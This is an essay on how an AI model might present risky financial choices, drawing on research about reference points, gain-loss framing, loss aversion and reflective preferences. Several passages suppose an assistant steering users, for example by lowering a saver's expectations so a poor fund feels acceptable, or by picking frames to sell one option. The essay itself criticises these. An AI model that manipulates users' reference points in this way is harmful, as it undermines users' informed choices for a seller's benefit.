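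For the user with the pension fund, the assistant could write that B has an even chance of paying $1,000 less than A. It could then add that the fund may end the year $20,000 above or below expectations, and that choosing B would move the final total by at most $1,200 either way.

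## Letting the user pick the reference point, or showing several frames

An assistant with access to a user's savings and pension fund can work out how Option B would change the year-end total, but it can't see that the user owes $20,500 in tuition in January or hopes to have $22,200 to cover moving costs as well. The user knows these figures and will live with the result, which is a good reason to let the user say what counts as a loss. Asking before any product is mentioned would also stop a bank from switching baselines.

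The other way to avoid a single default is to describe the options in several frames and leave the comparison to the user.

### A minimum, a current position and a goal

Wang and Johnson (2012), in *A tri-reference point theory of decision making under risk*, argue that people judge outcomes against three reference points: a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal. An outcome below the minimum is a failure, one between the minimum and the status quo is a loss, one between the status quo and the goal is a gain, and one that reaches the goal is a success. In this theory, the minimum matters most and the status quo least. People mainly try to stay above the minimum and reach the goal, so their willingness to take a risk depends on which reference points the outcomes could cross.

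Wang and Johnson tested the theory and found that people took both the goal and the minimum into account. In two later experiments, participants most often chose the option with the best chance of reaching a reference point, even when it was riskier or paid less on average. If people usually choose this way, an assistant that measures outcomes only from today's balance is using the least important of the three levels.

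Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that falling short of a goal feels like a loss, and that people react to it with the loss aversion and curvature that prospect theory describes. They present new evidence for this pattern and use it to explain earlier findings about goals. *Reference dependence*, a chapter of an online guide to behavioural economics, gives the example of Trish, who aims for 39 sit-ups but stops after 35. Sally also does 35 but had set a lower goal, so she is pleased while Trish is disappointed. This example is about how people feel afterwards, so it is weaker evidence about how they would choose between investments.

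### How the user's answer can settle the choice

Under the simplified rule, the minimum favours A, while the goal favours B, as the optimist's expectation of $22,200 did:

| Counted from | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,500 (the minimum) | 500 | ½ × 1,700 − ½ × 2 × 500 = 350 | A |
| $22,200 (the goal) | −2 × 1,200 = −2,400 | ½ × 0 − ½ × 2 × 2,200 = −2,200 | B |

A is certain to cover the tuition, while B has an even chance of leaving the user $500 short. But only B can also pay for the move. The user doesn't need to give an exact figure, because A stays ahead for any figure from $20,200 to $21,800, the same range as before.

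Many users will have both a minimum and a goal. If both rows of the table count equally, B is slightly better, with a total of −1,850 against A's −1,900. A is better once the minimum has more than 1⅓ times the weight of the goal. Knowing that the minimum matters more to the user therefore isn't enough to settle the choice. The assistant would also need to ask how much worse missing the tuition payment would be than having no money for the move.

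The simplified rule also understates how much a strict minimum matters. It treats being $1 short of the tuition as a loss of 2, although the user might lose their place on the course. For a minimum like this, the assistant should give the chance of falling below it, which is zero for A and 50% for B.

Asking only about the goal could harm the user. Suppose the pain of a shortfall equals its square root, as in the screening example. A user who measures outcomes against a goal of $22,200 would then prefer B to A even if B had only a 27% chance of paying out. B would pay $594 on average, compared with A's certain $1,000, and the user would have a 73% chance of being unable to pay the tuition.

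Even a user whose tuition is safe may be giving the goal too much weight. If they could easily borrow the last $1,200 for the move, A's shortfall is a minor inconvenience. If they would have to cancel the move, $21,000 may be little better than $20,500. To find out, the assistant can ask what the user would do if they fell short, which is easier to answer than an abstract question about what counts as a loss.

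### People have several reference points, and they barely agree

Levy, Ru and Tymula (2024), in *The gender reference point gap*, measured the reference points of 535 American adults in six ways. They asked participants what salary they expected in one year and in five years, and the lowest pay they would accept for an hour-long online study. Participants then made 107 choices between a sure sum and a lottery. Before and after this task, they said how much they expected to earn per choice. The researchers also estimated a reference point from the choices.

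The five stated figures were mostly weakly correlated. The two predictions about the task had a correlation of 0.42 and the two salary expectations 0.35, but no other pair was above about 0.10. The reference point estimated from people's choices was related to what they expected from the task, but not to their salary expectations or the pay they would accept. So an assistant should ask about the decision itself, because asking "What do you hope to earn this year?" may reveal very little about the reference point a user will use when choosing between A and B.

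The timing of the question matters too. The average prediction rose from $7.32 before the task to $16.85 afterwards, once people had seen the sums on offer. A user could likewise give one figure before hearing about B and a much higher one after.

These results weaken the case for letting users choose less than they seem to, because none of the five questions asked people which outcomes they would count as losses. The sixth measure comes from a model in which a payoff of x is worth x/(x + M). Its "reference point" M is the payoff worth half of the maximum, not a break-even point. A direct question about a tuition bill could well produce a steadier answer.

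A more serious worry is that people's answers reflect what they are used to. Women expected to be earning $44,426 one year later, about 21% less than men expected, and people who were more comfortable financially tended to have higher reference points. Women also expected about 19% less than men from the lottery task, although the payoffs were the same for everyone. The lottery gap could be due to chance, and it disappeared after the task. A user who has always been badly paid may therefore name a low figure, the same problem that arises with expectations. The assistant could first tell the user what similar people earn, but that would influence the answer, and the question itself may be a frame.

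### Giving both figures in one sentence

An assistant that shows several frames doesn't need to ask the user anything. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, rejects the claim that every expert has to choose a frame. A doctor can give both frames by telling a patient that five years after surgery, 90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead.

A patient who hears that "90% survive" an operation doesn't know how many would survive without it, so a sensible patient looks for clues in the doctor's wording. Gigerenzer cites experiments in which 80% to 94% of participants chose to describe a treatment by its survival rate when the alternative led to lower survival. Fewer did so when the alternative was better. A patient who hears only the survival rate can reasonably take it as a recommendation. Users could read the same hint into an assistant's wording, even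 if the model had no reason to prefer one option. Giving both the survival and death rates removes that hint, though the patient still needs to know what would happen without surgery.

Gigerenzer also writes that framing effects "tend to disappear" when people have full information. DeKay later found that a gap of about 10 percentage points remained, but this isn't quite a test of Gigerenzer's proposal. Each complete description in that experiment used the words of only one frame, so people read either that 200 are saved and 400 are not saved, or that 200 do not die and 400 die. Gigerenzer's sentence has a word from each frame. If every patient reads that sentence, there is no second version to produce a gap, but whether the combined sentence pushes people towards one of the options remains to be tested.

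### What people chose when they saw both

In several medical experiments, people who saw survival and mortality figures together chose much like those who saw only survival figures. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed graphs of survival, mortality or both to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia, and asked whether they would have preventive surgery. Those who saw only mortality graphs answered questions about the graphs less accurately than the other two groups. They were also less likely than either group to choose surgery, according to Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*.

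Peng and colleagues gave 404 Chinese medical students a choice between two cancer treatments. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 50 survive the operation and 40 are alive after five years. All 100 survive radiation therapy, but only 20 are alive after five years. Some students chose for themselves and others advised a patient, on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery). Their average answers were:

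| Figures shown | Choosing for themselves | Advising a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| Survival and mortality | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Mortality only | 2.28 | 2.16 |

The wording made no clear difference to students choosing for themselves. Among students giving advice, those who saw only mortality figures favoured radiation more strongly than the other two groups, which did not clearly differ from each other. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from a randomised study, in which participants found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable under negative wording than under positive or mixed wording.

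But the combined version doesn't always have the same effect as the survival version. In a survey, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recent hospital patients read about a new drug that raised survival from 94% to 96% but had more side effects. Among the doctors, 51.8% rated the drug as more effective than the old one when they saw survival rates, 68.3% when they saw mortality rates of 4% and 6%, and 93.8% when they read that it cut mortality by a third. Doctors who saw all three descriptions were close to the mortality group, at 69.8%, and the patients' answers followed the same pattern. Showing all three together removed most of the exaggeration that "by a third" had produced, but it didn't bring people to the midpoint between the survival and mortality groups.

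Mortality figures made surgery less attractive in Philadelphia but made the drug look better. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed research on how people compare health risks and found both patterns. The evidence is strong that people find a therapy more attractive when told it cuts the chance of death from 10% to 5% than when told it raises survival from 90% to 95%. The evidence is moderate that they find a risky treatment more attractive in survival terms when the alternative is a certain bad outcome. An assistant therefore can't treat mortality wording as the cautious choice in every case, which strengthens the argument for giving both figures. But the review's guidance on treatment choices compares gain wording only with loss wording, so it doesn't show how well giving both works.

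### Prompting people to look at a choice differently

An assistant could also encourage users to consider other perspectives without writing out each frame. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested something close to this in a trial reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In the trial, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered a series of questions in one of four groups. The first group had no AI help. The second could choose to consult a language model, Gemini Flash 2.5. The third had to send the model at least one message before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but BIT had told the model to withhold answers and ask open-ended questions, such as "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?"

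The trial tested four biases, and gain-loss framing was not among them. For sunk costs, people had booked a hotel meeting room before a better one became available for free, and BIT measured how many more kept the hotel room after paying $300 than after paying $30. For outcome bias, people imagined driving a taxi to the airport by the more reliable of two routes, and the researchers measured how many more switched to the worse route after a passenger missed a flight. For the decoy effect, they added a poor-value magazine subscription and measured how far the share choosing the cheapest one fell. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points:

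| Condition | Sunk costs | Outcome bias | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29 | 32 | 10 |
| Optional AI | 23 | 26 | 18 |
| Required AI, free to give answers | 16 | 10 | 30 |
| Required AI, asking questions | 24 | 25 | 17 |

In the anchoring task, people saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day. Without AI, the median guess was about 24,000 higher among people who saw 50,000 than among those who saw 100. When people had to consult the model and it could give answers, the difference was only about 2,000.

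The version that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but it did make people's answers to two trolley problems more alike. In one problem, a person saves five lives by switching a train to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing someone in front of it. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice the similarity. But it also points out that Kantian ethics treats the two acts differently, so more consistent answers aren't necessarily better.

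The model did best on questions with a right answer, such as the number of births or the more reliable route. A choice between A and B may have no right answer, so the trial doesn't show that direct advice would help there. The decoy result is another reason for caution about direct advice, because the model correctly identified that the poor-value subscription made the most expensive one look better, but still called the expensive one the most logical choice.

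The improvements also didn't last. When people later answered similar questions without AI, about gym classes and a cinema ticket, those who had used the model did no better than the rest. All of these results are uncertain because many people dropped out, and BIT calculated that under the worst assumptions some effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### Length, order and frames that disagree

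The dropouts are evidence that people are more likely to quit when asked to do more. In the group without AI, 94% finished the survey, taking a median of six minutes. When people had to consult the model, 70% finished if it could give answers and 65% if it asked questions, and both groups took almost ten minutes. People spent some of that time waiting for the model to reply, so reading extra frames would probably put off fewer of them. Still, describing two options in four frames each takes eight descriptions, and a user may read only the first.

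That makes the order important. DeKay notes that listing the sure option first can enlarge the framing effect, and therefore randomized the order. An assistant could do the same to avoid pushing all its users in one direction, but each user would still see one option and one frame first. The combined version in the cancer experiment began with the patients who survived each treatment, which may be one reason the answers were close to those of the survival group.

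The hardest problem is what a user should do when the frames favour different options. *Framing Effects in Choices between Multioutcome Life-expectancy Lotteries* (Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein, 1999) studied a choice much like an assistant's choice between showing gains and losses and showing totals. People chose between two extra drugs that would lengthen or shorten the 20 years of life they would gain from a first drug. One group of 116 saw the effects of the extra drugs separately, and another 100 people saw the combined totals. Preferences reversed between the groups only when one description presented the outcomes as gains and the other presented them as losses.

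Another 100 people saw both descriptions before choosing. This reduced or removed the framing effect in some situations, but their choices did not consistently match those of either group. Bernstein and colleagues thought showing both informs people more fully, but concluded it was unclear which choice reflected people's true preferences. Confronting people with their own inconsistent choices is a different test, and may reveal more about those preferences.

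Users also can't settle a disagreement between frames by counting them. In the savings example, B is better when measured from today's balance or the goal, while A is better when measured from the sure option or the minimum. An assistant built to sell B could break this tie by adding another low baseline, such as the user's balance last year.

The two proposals work better together. If the assistant asks for the user's minimum and goal first, it can leave out frames irrelevant to the user's plans and describe each option once. It could write that A leaves $21,000, which covers the tuition and $500 of the $1,700 move, and that B has an even chance of leaving $22,200, which covers both, or $20,000, which is $500 less than the tuition.

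## Is reacting to a reference point a preference or a mistake?

Ending up $500 short of the tuition has obvious consequences for the user, but many losses have no consequences beyond the user's comparison of the outcome with a reference point. A user who expected $21,000 and ends the year with $20,000 may be able to pay every bill and still wish they had turned down Option B.

The proposals differ over how much that wish should count. If the shortfall itself matters to the user, showing only totals omits something they care about, while describing outcomes relative to their expectation or goal includes it. If the extra weight people give to losses is an error of judgement, describing B as risking a $1,000 shortfall encourages the error, and showing totals helps correct it. The case for broad bracketing depends less on which is true, because even someone who gives losses twice the weight of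 gains has reason to accept many small, favourable risks.

### A number for the disagreement

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent the question with a single number, π. In their model, people choose based on an outcome's ordinary value plus a gain-loss part that depends on the reference point. To work out how well off a choice leaves someone, an evaluator adds the ordinary value to π times the gain-loss part. Setting π to 0 treats the reaction to the reference point as a bias, and setting it to 1 treats it as a preference. Reck and Seibold leave π to the evaluator's judgement rather than estimating it, and work out what follows from each answer.

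In the simplest version, gains count at face value, while each dollar below the reference point subtracts an extra amount. If that amount is one dollar, losses count double, as in the simplified rule. For a user who expects $21,000, A is then worth 1,000. B pays 1,100 on average but has a 50% chance of falling $1,000 short, so it is worth 1,100 − 500π.

The user picks A whatever the evaluator thinks, because people choose by the full sum. A is the right choice if π is 1, but it gives up $100 on average if π is 0. Reck and Seibold allow only those two values. If π could fall in between, A would be better whenever π was above 0.2, so an assistant that gave the user's dislike of losses even a quarter of its full weight would have no reason to talk them out of A.

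### What happens when the reference point moves

Reck and Seibold study sure outcomes, such as how much of something to buy. Suppose an employee can buy extra days of leave for $200 each, and x days are worth 400x − 10x² dollars to them. Without a reference point, the employee would do best to buy 10 days, which are worth $3,000 and cost $2,000. But they think of 20 days as normal, and each day short of that hurts as much as losing another $100, so they buy 15.

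| Days that seem normal | Days bought | Net value if π = 0 | Net value if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | $750 | $250 |
| 15 | 15 | $750 | $750 |
| 12 | 12 | $960 | $960 |
| 10 or fewer | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When the normal number falls from 20 to 15, the employee still buys 15 days but no longer feels deprived. This is a direct effect, worth $500 if π is 1 and nothing if π is 0. When it falls from 15 to 12, the employee stops buying three days that cost more than they are worth, and is $210 better off whether π is 0 or 1. This gain is a behavioural effect if π is 0, because it comes from correcting the employee's choice. Reck and Seibold count it as a direct effect if π is 1, because the employee was already choosing as well as the reference point allowed.

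They prove that for sure outcomes, π affects how much a change in the reference point helps or harms someone, but not whether it helps or harms them. The proof leaves out the curvature in prospect theory.

For a choice between risks, even the direction can depend on π. Reck and Seibold's 2025 slides list welfare under uncertainty as a question for further work, and extending their formula to the savings example gives a mixed answer:

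| Reference point | The user picks | Value if π = 0 | Value if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22,200 | B | 1,100 | 0 |
| $21,000 | A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $20,000 | B | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Persuading an optimist to expect $21,000 instead of $22,200 moves them from B to A. This helps them by 1,000 if their disappointment counts and harms them by 100 if it doesn't. Lowering the expectation further, to $20,000, moves them back to B and helps them by 100 whether or not disappointment counts.

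### When German workers retire

Reck and Seibold apply their model to German workers born in 1946, whose pension system presented 65 as the normal age to retire. These workers were about 30 times more likely to retire in the month they turned 65 than would be expected from the pattern at nearby ages, although the pension rules rewarded extra work more after 65 than before. Reck and Seibold infer that people treat retiring later than normal as a loss of leisure. Raising the normal age therefore lowers the reference point, which is the amount of retirement people think of as normal.

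In a 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. The table gives the total effect per worker, including the effect on the pension system's finances.

| Reform | If π = 0 | If π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Raise the pension credit for each year worked past 65 from 6% to 10.44% | +€8,219 | −€523 |

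Raising the normal retirement age looks good whether workers' reaction to it is a preference or a mistake. The larger credit for retiring later helps if they retire too early by mistake. But if they really do mind working past the normal age, the credit pays them to bear a loss greater than the value of the extra work. The best credit would be 20.4% a year if the reaction is a mistake (π = 0) and 7.8% if it is a preference (π = 1).

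Workers may not benefit from a higher normal retirement age, because such reforms often cut pensions for people who retire before it. With such cuts, the pension system gains €10,017 per worker, while the average worker loses €2,379 if π is 0 or €1,268 if π is 1.

In an earlier abstract, Reck and Seibold wrote that lowering reference points generally improves welfare, unless effects on other people or other biases outweigh the benefit. They dropped that general claim from the published abstract. There they write that the direction of the welfare effect depends on the form of the gain-loss part, and they report benefits only from "local increases" in the retirement age, meaning increases to an age close to the current one.

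The general claim holds for the simple version of the model. In Reck and Seibold's supplemental appendix, lower reference points never do harm if people feel losses of only one good. But a worker might also feel a loss when their income falls below what they would have had by retiring at the normal age. In that case, the best reference point is the choice the person would make without one, and a lower reference point does harm. When this second kind of loss is included, the benefit of the higher retirement age falls to €2,713 if π is 1 but stays at about €7,630 if π is 0.

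Choices can't always show which version is right. The appendix proves that the simple version fits exactly the same behaviour as one in which gains bring extra pleasure, but if π is 1, the second version implies that a reference point can never be too low. The same choices could also come from people who undervalue gains rather than feeling losses more strongly, which would make higher reference points better. Reck and Seibold set that possibility aside because of psychological and neurological evidence that losses cause distress.

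### Lowering a user's sights

An assistant could use these results to make users feel better off without improving their options. Before presenting a fund with a poor return, it could mention that many savers earned nothing last year. A user who would have been disappointed by the return might then see it as a gain, and if π is 1, that change alone makes them better off.

An assistant can help a user by lowering unrealistic expectations, and it can openly explain why it is doing so. But bringing up the unlucky savers to make the user content with a poor fund would be manipulation, even if the figures were accurate, because the method works only while the user doesn't notice it.

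The model also leaves out how high expectations can help people. In the model, moving the reference point doesn't change the available options, so contentment has no downside. But an underpaid employee who comes to see their salary as normal may stop asking for a raise. The German simulation gives another reason for caution, because the pension system gains from the workers' lower expectations, while the workers lose once the reform cuts their pensions. A bank whose assistant lowers its customers' expectations would be in a similar position to the pension system.

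Reck and Seibold note that Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that people's expectations are correct, partly because people in their model would otherwise want to expect as little as possible. An assistant can adopt a similar rule and change a user's expectations only to make them more accurate.

### Judging a frame by how the outcome feels

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman suggested choosing the frame that best predicts how the outcome will feel. In 1984, they developed the idea by distinguishing an outcome's decision value, or its weight in a choice, from its experience value, or the pleasure or pain it brings. By this test, a good frame leads people to weigh each outcome about as heavily as they will feel it.

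The test can identify a framing effect as a mistake when the frame changes what people choose but not what they later experience. Describing cancer treatments by survival rates instead of mortality rates can change which one a patient chooses, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it unlikely to affect what the patient goes through afterwards. The test still doesn't show which treatment the patient should have chosen.

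A frame can also change how an outcome feels. In one study that Kahneman and Tversky cite, 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, yet only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. Paying for insurance may really hurt less than losing the same $50, so each description could accurately predict the feeling it helps create. In that case, checking the descriptions against how people feel wouldn't show which one to use.

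People can harm themselves to protect a description that feels better. Kahneman and Tversky borrow an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which a man pays for a tennis club membership and then develops tennis elbow. He keeps playing in agony to avoid wasting the fee. They suggest that this lets him keep seeing the fee as the cost of playing rather than as money lost.

Some feelings also fade when people think about them. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would for a $125 one. They accept that people may enjoy the saving more on the cheaper calculator, so the difference need not be an error. But they add that the pleasure may fade once someone realises they wouldn't have made the same effort to save $10 on a $200 purchase.

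### Losses often hurt less than people expect

People expect to feel worse after losing a small gamble than they actually do. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave 51 students $5 each and then tossed a coin that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. The students expected losing $3 to affect their mood more than winning $5 would. The winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later.

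Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students to predict what they would think about. Among the 12 who then lost, about 63% had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29% did. About 42% had expected to think about still being $2 ahead, and 75% did.

The losers had, in effect, changed their reference point. Before the toss they compared the outcomes with the $5 in their hands, and afterwards many compared them with what they had when they arrived. A user who takes B and ends up with $20,000 might take comfort in having lost none of their savings, which would be a reason to describe that outcome as no change from today rather than as a $1,000 shortfall. But the $5 was a gift, so losing it was easy to explain away, and a user who lost part of their own savings could not console themselves as easily.

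In their other experiment, players finished a card game either $4 up or $4 down. The losers were no less happy than the winners, although people who only watched the game expected losing to have a larger effect than winning. Only 25 people played, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses may hurt more than equal gains please, but argue that people would still overestimate the pain. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and that professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get tenure.

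*Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* provides the closest evidence to an assistant's questions about savings. It followed investors from 2008 to 2010, when they often experienced both gains and losses. Investors were twice as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones when looking ahead, but this effect shrank by more than half when they rated returns they had already experienced.

If that means the extra weight on losses fell from 1 to below 0.5, the λ that matches their experience is below 1.5. It could be above or below 1.2, the value at which a user who expects $21,000 switches between A and B. Correcting the forecast of how a loss will feel could therefore change the choice, but these figures aren't precise enough to show whether the choice should change.

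An assistant also can't infer from a user's caution that a loss would hurt them badly. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse they were when choosing. Reck and Seibold, however, read more recent research as evidence that the pain of losing is real rather than a forecasting error. These findings are compatible, because losses may hurt without hurting the most loss-averse people more than others.

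### Caring about more than the feeling

Even if we could predict perfectly how people would feel after a loss, that would not prove that loss aversion is a mistake. An heir may refuse to sell a grandparent's house even though they know they would stop missing it within a year. Kahneman and Tversky presumed that people are entitled to their own values. They objected to playing safe with gains and gambling with losses because the combination can leave people worse off whatever happens, as in the paired choices that cost people $10.

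This reply is convincing for a family house but weaker for B's $1,000 shortfall, because the user would lose only a figure they had in mind. Many users might no longer see a reason to avoid the disappointment if they learned it would pass within a day. But a user may have made plans or promises based on that figure, and the assistant can't tell this from the figure alone.

Kermer and colleagues measured how people felt after the coin toss, but a saver who picks B may worry for a year before learning the result. That worry is part of the experience, even if the loss is easy to bear when it comes.

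### Deferring to the user's attitude to risk

The assistant could instead respect the user's attitude to risk without deciding whether it is a mistake. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss how an AI system should handle risk when it acts for someone, and ask whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake or only as a means to other things.

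In their example, a financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only to protect the money, they have lost nothing they value. But if they also cared about avoiding such risks, the adviser has deprived them of something they value, despite the profit.

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three rules from Thoma for someone acting on another person's behalf: use any reasonable attitude to risk, follow an outside standard, or defer to that person's own attitude. They find deference most plausible when an AI system represents its user, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings. They leave the question open for systems that people use as tools.

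An assistant that describes A and B but leaves the choice to the user is closer to a tool. Deferring to the user would still affect its wording, because it shouldn't choose a frame to make the user bolder or more cautious. If it thinks the user is overestimating how much a loss will hurt, it can say so and give the evidence.

Deferring to the user doesn't settle which frame is right, though. The user in the savings example has a single attitude to losses but prefers A or B depending on the baseline. If the assistant supplies the baseline and then defers to the resulting choice, it is partly deferring to its own wording. To defer to the user, it would also need to respect any reference point they had before the conversation.

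A person's attitudes can also conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about each investment and about having enough money at retirement. Choosing the safest investment every time would probably leave the client with a smaller pension. A narrow frame draws attention to the risk of each investment and a broad frame to the risk of retiring with too little, so the assistant's choice of frame favours one kind of caution over the other.

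Clatterbuck and colleagues also mention the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. If that view also applied to describing options, a default frame should at least make possible losses easy to see. But the case for extending it is weak, because a user who reads the description can still make their own choice.

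### What evidence could settle

Better studies could resolve much of the dispute about feelings. Researchers could ask savers how they expect a loss to feel, follow them for a year with their own money at stake, and record how they feel while waiting and after the result. They could also describe the same product differently to different savers and test whether the wording still affects how they feel when the result arrives. If the wording changed only their choices, its effect would be a mistake under the experience test.

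Measuring feelings could also help distinguish versions of the gain-loss part that predict the same choices. Researchers could gather another kind of evidence by telling people how much they tend to overestimate the pain of losing and letting them revise their choices.

None of these studies could determine π. Suppose they found that B's shortfall bothers people for a day, and that many people who know this still choose A. Someone who thinks only feelings matter could call choosing A a mistake, because an extra $100 on average outweighs a day's disappointment. Someone who thinks people can reasonably care about a loss beyond how it feels could call it a preference. These two people could disagree about which frame the assistant should use even if they agreed on every measurement.

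## Which choices people keep after reflection

People who disagree about how much B's $1,000 shortfall should count may still agree to use the user's reflective preferences as the standard. A good default frame would then lead users to choose at first what they would still choose after reflection. To find that frame, researchers need to know what people do when they notice that their choices conflict, and whether they settle on an answer.

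### One retirement problem shown in seven ways

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied which choices people keep after reflection with 596 students at Cornell University, 237 of whom returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students imagined investing for retirement, and every outcome was an amount they could spend each year from age 65.

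In one version, students considered a choice at age 35 between a safe investment that paid $100,000 a year and a risky one that was equally likely to do well or badly. If they chose the risky investment, they would choose again at 50. After a good result, they could have $150,000 a year or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. After a bad result, they could have $72,000 a year or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

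The researchers presented this problem in seven frames. Two showed a single choice at age 50, one on its own and the other with the rest of the plan greyed out. In a third, students decided in advance what they would do at 50, and in a fourth, they made a complete plan from age 35. In the remaining three, students compared two complete plans, shown as paths through a diagram, as two-stage gambles or as one-stage gambles.

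One plan, described in two stages, offered a 50% chance of $150,000 and, if that failed, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The equivalent one-stage description was a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. When students compared two plans of this kind, 25% chose one of them in the two-stage version and 43% chose it in the one-stage version.

The researchers then showed students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer, swap both or leave them alone. They made their answers consistent in 46.0% of these cases. As a placebo, the researchers also showed them pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of those, so they were not just changing whatever they were asked about.

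Students went through their conflicts twice in each session. Among those who attended both sessions, the share of possible conflicts that actually occurred changed as follows:

| Descriptions compared | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| A choice at 50 alone, or with the rest of the plan greyed out | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| A choice at 50 when it arrives, or decided in advance | 12.3% | 6.1% |
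| Choices at 50 by themselves, or as part of a plan that passes up the safe investment | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| A plan made step by step, or chosen from pairs of complete plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Complete plans, or the two-stage gambles they amount to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Two-stage gambles, or the same gambles in one stage | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All comparisons | 22.4% | 8.4% |

The improvement partly wore off between sessions. The overall rate rose from 11.0% at the end of the first session to 15.1% at the start of the second. By the end, about a third of the students had no conflicts left, compared with 4% at the beginning.

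Some students may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different option in another, because "but" suggests an error. Matching options also had the same labels in different frames, which made it easy to see which answers would look consistent.

A better test is whether students gave the same answers in both sessions. If they had revised their answers only to make them consistent with each other, they could have settled on one consistent set in the first session and a different one in the second. Agreement between the sessions was 68.1% for first answers and 72.2% for reconsidered ones, compared with the 49.2% expected from random choices. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% for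 first answers to 77.7% for reconsidered ones.

Reconsidered choices are therefore somewhat more stable than first reactions, but stability increased much less than conflicts fell. When students considered the same sums again a few weeks later, their reconsidered answers changed more than a fifth of the time.

Reconsidering didn't clearly make the students bolder or more cautious. They tended to revise towards the riskier option, but in a statistical model their average attitude to risk didn't change, while the variance of their random errors fell by about 70%. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that most of the students were willing to take these risks from the start, so their errors mainly made them look more cautious than they were. Older savers might revise towards the safer option.

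### The option they had passed up

Only one kind of conflict didn't fade. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had passed up the safe investment at 35 or had never been offered it. This conflict occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at first and 14.2% at the end. The paper's results table lists the principle these students broke as "Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices". The introduction uses a similar name, but that name belongs to the first row of the table above, where conflicts fell sharply.

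This is the study's closest link to reference points, since a user who gets nothing from B may still think on reflection that it's reasonable to compare that outcome with A's $1,000. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which the forgone investment shifts the reference point and makes people take more risk later. About as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so this version doesn't explain the result.

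Students also gave similar reasons for keeping this conflict as for keeping others. When they kept it, they said the situations were different enough to justify different choices 55.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for all the conflicts they kept. A quarter of the time, they said the options were equally good. The result is a reason not to dismiss every reaction to a forgone option as a mistake, but it applies to a minority of choices and needs to be replicated.

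### No frame predicted the final answers

An assistant could skip the procedure if people's first answers in one frame were close to their final answers. Benjamin and colleagues looked for such a frame and found none. Students didn't move towards the answers they had given in the frames that seemed simplest, so simplicity is not enough reason to make a frame the default.

The experiment also does not test the main dispute about reference points. All seven frames described outcomes as yearly spending, so no outcome appeared as a gain in one frame and a loss in another. The study compares isolated choices, whole plans and combined gambles, so it is most relevant to narrow and broad bracketing. It provides no evidence on whether a user who chooses B when counting from $20,000 and A when counting from $21,000 would keep one of those answers after reflection. Benjamin and colleagues leave loss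 aversion to future work.

A few studies have tested how reflection changes the effect of gain and loss wording. In 1991, Miller and Fagley found that people who wrote down their reasons before choosing were not affected by whether a problem was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In three experiments published in 1997, Sieck and Yates found that writing reasons reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Writing reasons can also make some kinds of decisions worse, so the choices people make after doing it aren't necessarily better.

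Two other studies, by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky in 1988 and by Druckman in 2001, showed people both wordings together. The share who took the gamble fell between the shares for each wording alone. Druckman treated this middle figure as a measure of preferences without framing. But each person made only one choice, so the middle figure could also come from some people following the gain wording and others the loss wording.

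### Arguments persuade people in both directions

Researchers can also prompt reflection by explaining a principle of rational choice, then checking whether people adopt it. The best-known test concerns the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that are the same whichever option a person picks.

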